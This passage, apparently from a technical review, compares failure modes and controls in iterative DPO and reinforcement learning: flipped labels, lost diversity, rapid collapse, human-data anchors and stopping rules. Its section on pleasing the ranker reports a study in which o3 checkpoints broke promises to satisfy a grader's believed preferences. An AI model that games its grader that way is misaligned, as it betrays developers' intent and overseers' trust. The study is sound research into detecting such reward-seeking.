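Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured the effect of random errors on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. A reward model ranked new responses between the three rounds of DPO, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels. The table gives win rates (%) against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. "Merged" is their own method.

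| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Standard, round 2 | Standard, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Standard DPO improved in every round without flipped labels, but with 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the third round undid part or nearly all of the earlier gains. The decline was steeper on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rate with 10% flipped fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in that round.

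TPMM-DPO replaces the reference model with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The reference model is a weighted average of the latest policy and earlier ones. A short training run on preference pairs sets the weights, with a bonus for spreading them across the policies. Averaging weakens changes that only the latest policy contains and largely preserves those that persist across several policies, so the latest round's mistakes have less influence on the next round. With 10% of the labels flipped, learned weights reached 68.4% in the third round, compared with 63.7% for a simple average. The method requires storing the earlier policies and training a handful of weights.

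Merging helped by 6.9 points even when no labels were flipped, possibly because the reward model's own labels contained mistakes. When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information about which response is better, and no reference model can restore it. A real ranker's errors are harder to handle than random flips because they tend to repeat, and averaging can't remove a bias that every policy has learned.

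### Loss of variety and uneven gains

A model's accuracy can rise while its other abilities decline. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. Their methods included iterative DPO, which trained each model on correct and incorrect solutions from the 50 it had written for each problem. Accuracy generally rose, but levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

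A later Mistral model solved some problems that the first fine-tuned version had missed, but the first version solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts. Guessing could explain this result on multiple-choice questions, but not in mathematics or programming. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

Solutions also became more alike in their wording, meaning and equations. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than iterative fine-tuning did. Correct solutions lost variety as well as incorrect ones, though the usual training goal doesn't require this. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the best policy leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The loss of variety must therefore come from how training approaches that goal. Finite samples contain few of the rarer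 solutions, and the squeezing effect shifts probability towards text that is already likely.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model on school mathematics and tested it on algebra problems from a harder dataset. Iterative DPO raised its overall accuracy, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

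The gap alone doesn't prove their conclusion that the model improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on level 1 and from 10% to 12% on level 5, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.80 even though both had improved. The gap does show that the gains were uneven, which an average would conceal.

Iterative DPO, or DPO alternating with fine-tuning, worked best when the first model's samples were correct more than half the time. Below that, fine-tuning on correct solutions alone usually worked better. This rule held for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

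### Rapid collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can destroy an ability much faster. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on programming problems with REINFORCE, using automatic tests as the reward. In a single long run, the share of problems solved rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The problems and the reward stayed the same, and the run used no learned ranker.

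A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Over three successive runs of 50 steps, training without the penalty ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, and training with it ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that in later runs the penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that had already deteriorated. That can't explain the collapse in the first run, because the reference model hadn't deteriorated yet.

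Stopping early helped more. In chains of ten short runs, Lin started each run from the previous run's best checkpoint and stopped it three steps after the point where the previous run had peaked. The final score averaged 22.2%, compared with 11.8% for standard training, although the early-stopping figure comes from only three chains. GRPO reached 20.7% without early stopping. Its score still fell about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run, as REINFORCE's did, but more of its progress carried over from one run to the next.

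These results may not carry over to ranking losses. A DPO round uses a fixed set of pairs, and each pair loses weight as the policy learns to separate its two responses, which limits how far one round can push the policy. The third-round decline that Fu and Xue report suggests that iterative DPO has a slower version of the problem, but the rapid collapse is evidence about reinforcement learning.

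### A small amount of human data as an anchor

A little outside data might keep a loop from drifting if the cause is that nothing outside the loop corrects the policy. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with R-Few, in which one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Each prompt for the question writer includes zero to five human examples, and the answering model trains on a mixture of human and generated questions.

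With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the earlier method R-Zero, which uses no human data, averaged 53.7 over nine benchmarks. R-Few reached 55.1 with 1% of a dataset of 232,000 questions and 56.7 with 5%. Some of that gain comes from R-Few's selection of medium-difficulty questions rather than from the human data. Without that selection, its average on mathematics fell from 71.0 to 69.1.

The human examples had a clearer effect on drift. R-Zero's questions lost almost half their variety in the first 50 steps and then became much longer, while R-Few's questions stayed varied and about the same length. Both methods use reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues measured the questions, not the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about ranking a policy's responses.

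*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an anchor with DPO itself. It used about 11,000 conversations in which a user had complained about a chatbot's answer. That answer became the rejected response, and the current policy wrote the chosen response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to do better. In the iterative DPO comparison, the rejected response was instead one the policy wrote without seeing the complaint.

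After a short warm-up on other data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model won 42.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Iterative DPO lowered this to 40.4% and then 35.8%, while DRIFT raised it to 43.9% and then 46.6%. Most of DRIFT's gain over the warm-up model came with longer answers, since its length-controlled win rate was 42.7%, compared with 42.1% after the warm-up.

The 14-billion-parameter model was less stable. It reached 48.6% with DRIFT, then fell to 45.3% after the second round. On a smaller sample of about 4,000 conversations, iterative DPO finished ahead of DRIFT, at 48.3% against 46.8%. Neither method used a ranker to check that the supposedly improved responses were better, so wrong labels may explain some of the declines. Real complaints tie part of the data to failures that happened in use, but they don't guarantee that the model improves with every round.

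### Learning to please the ranker

A policy might also learn to represent what the ranker rewards and act on that representation, even where the developer wants something else. A policy can pick up a habit such as saying "Okay" without representing the ranker at all. A policy that aims at what the ranker rewards is hard to detect because, as long as the ranker rewards what the developer intends, it behaves the same as one that aims at what the developer intends.

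Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

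The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned the opposite. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, though not equally on every evaluation.

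Højmark and colleagues studied only reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether ranking losses have the same effect. Iterative DPO with a constant ranker also rewards a policy for predicting that ranker's preferences across many prompts. But a few rounds on stored pairs give the policy far less practice than a long reinforcement learning run. Running the same test on checkpoints from successive DPO rounds would answer the question directly.

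### How the controls compare

The table sets out the evidence for six common controls. The figures come from different models and tests, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Control | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | In RRHF with continuous sampling, cut perplexity from 63.8 to 19.8 | Needs a reference model and tuning, and failed in Lin's runs |
| Replaying human or other outside data | R-Few gained 3.0 points with 5% human data, and DICE gained 0.15 points from old pairs | R-Few's gain includes other changes, and DICE's old pairs had AI labels |
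| Capping the self-generated share | Replacing 10% of pairs gave 39.4%, and 20% gave 39.2% | May hold back models that learn best from their own responses |
| Length correction | Raised DICE's first-round win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% | Leaves other exploits in place |
| Second reward model for evaluation | Reveals when the ranker's score stops tracking quality | May share the ranker's mistakes |
| Stopping rule | Raised the final score in Lin's chains from 11.8% to 22.2% | Needs frequent, independent evaluation |

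A KL penalty limits every kind of change, so it suits a developer who doesn't yet know what the ranker gets wrong. Resetting the reference model after each round weakens the penalty, and merging earlier policies into the reference restores some of its effect. A length correction takes little compute and targets the known bias toward long answers, but too strong a correction makes answers too short, as happened with DICE.

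Replay and caps both keep outside text in the data. The evidence for a cap is especially weak, because the experiment in the table measured chat quality, not protection against overoptimisation. In Sun and colleagues' study, Llama 3 did best when it trained only on its own responses. For a model like that, a cap could do more harm than good. A cap also doesn't set a firm limit on an exploit. A phrase that appears in 4% of chosen responses and 0.2% of rejected ones is still 20 times as common in chosen responses, and DPO can extrapolate from that difference.

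A second reward model works best as a check if it was trained on different data and belongs to a different model family. Fu and Xue's "gold" reward model also labelled their training pairs, so its scores aren't an independent check, but their win rates are, because they come from a separate judge. Human ratings of a small sample also help, particularly when the ranker and the evaluator are both language models.

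Stopping rules need an independent measure of quality, since the ranker's own score may still be rising when quality falls. They also can't produce a better model than the best checkpoint training has already reached. By contrast, training with Dynalize ended with higher quality than the best checkpoint of training without it, and so did merging when up to 30% of labels were flipped. A developer with a small budget can still get most of the protection by saving a checkpoint after every round, evaluating each one independently and keeping the best.
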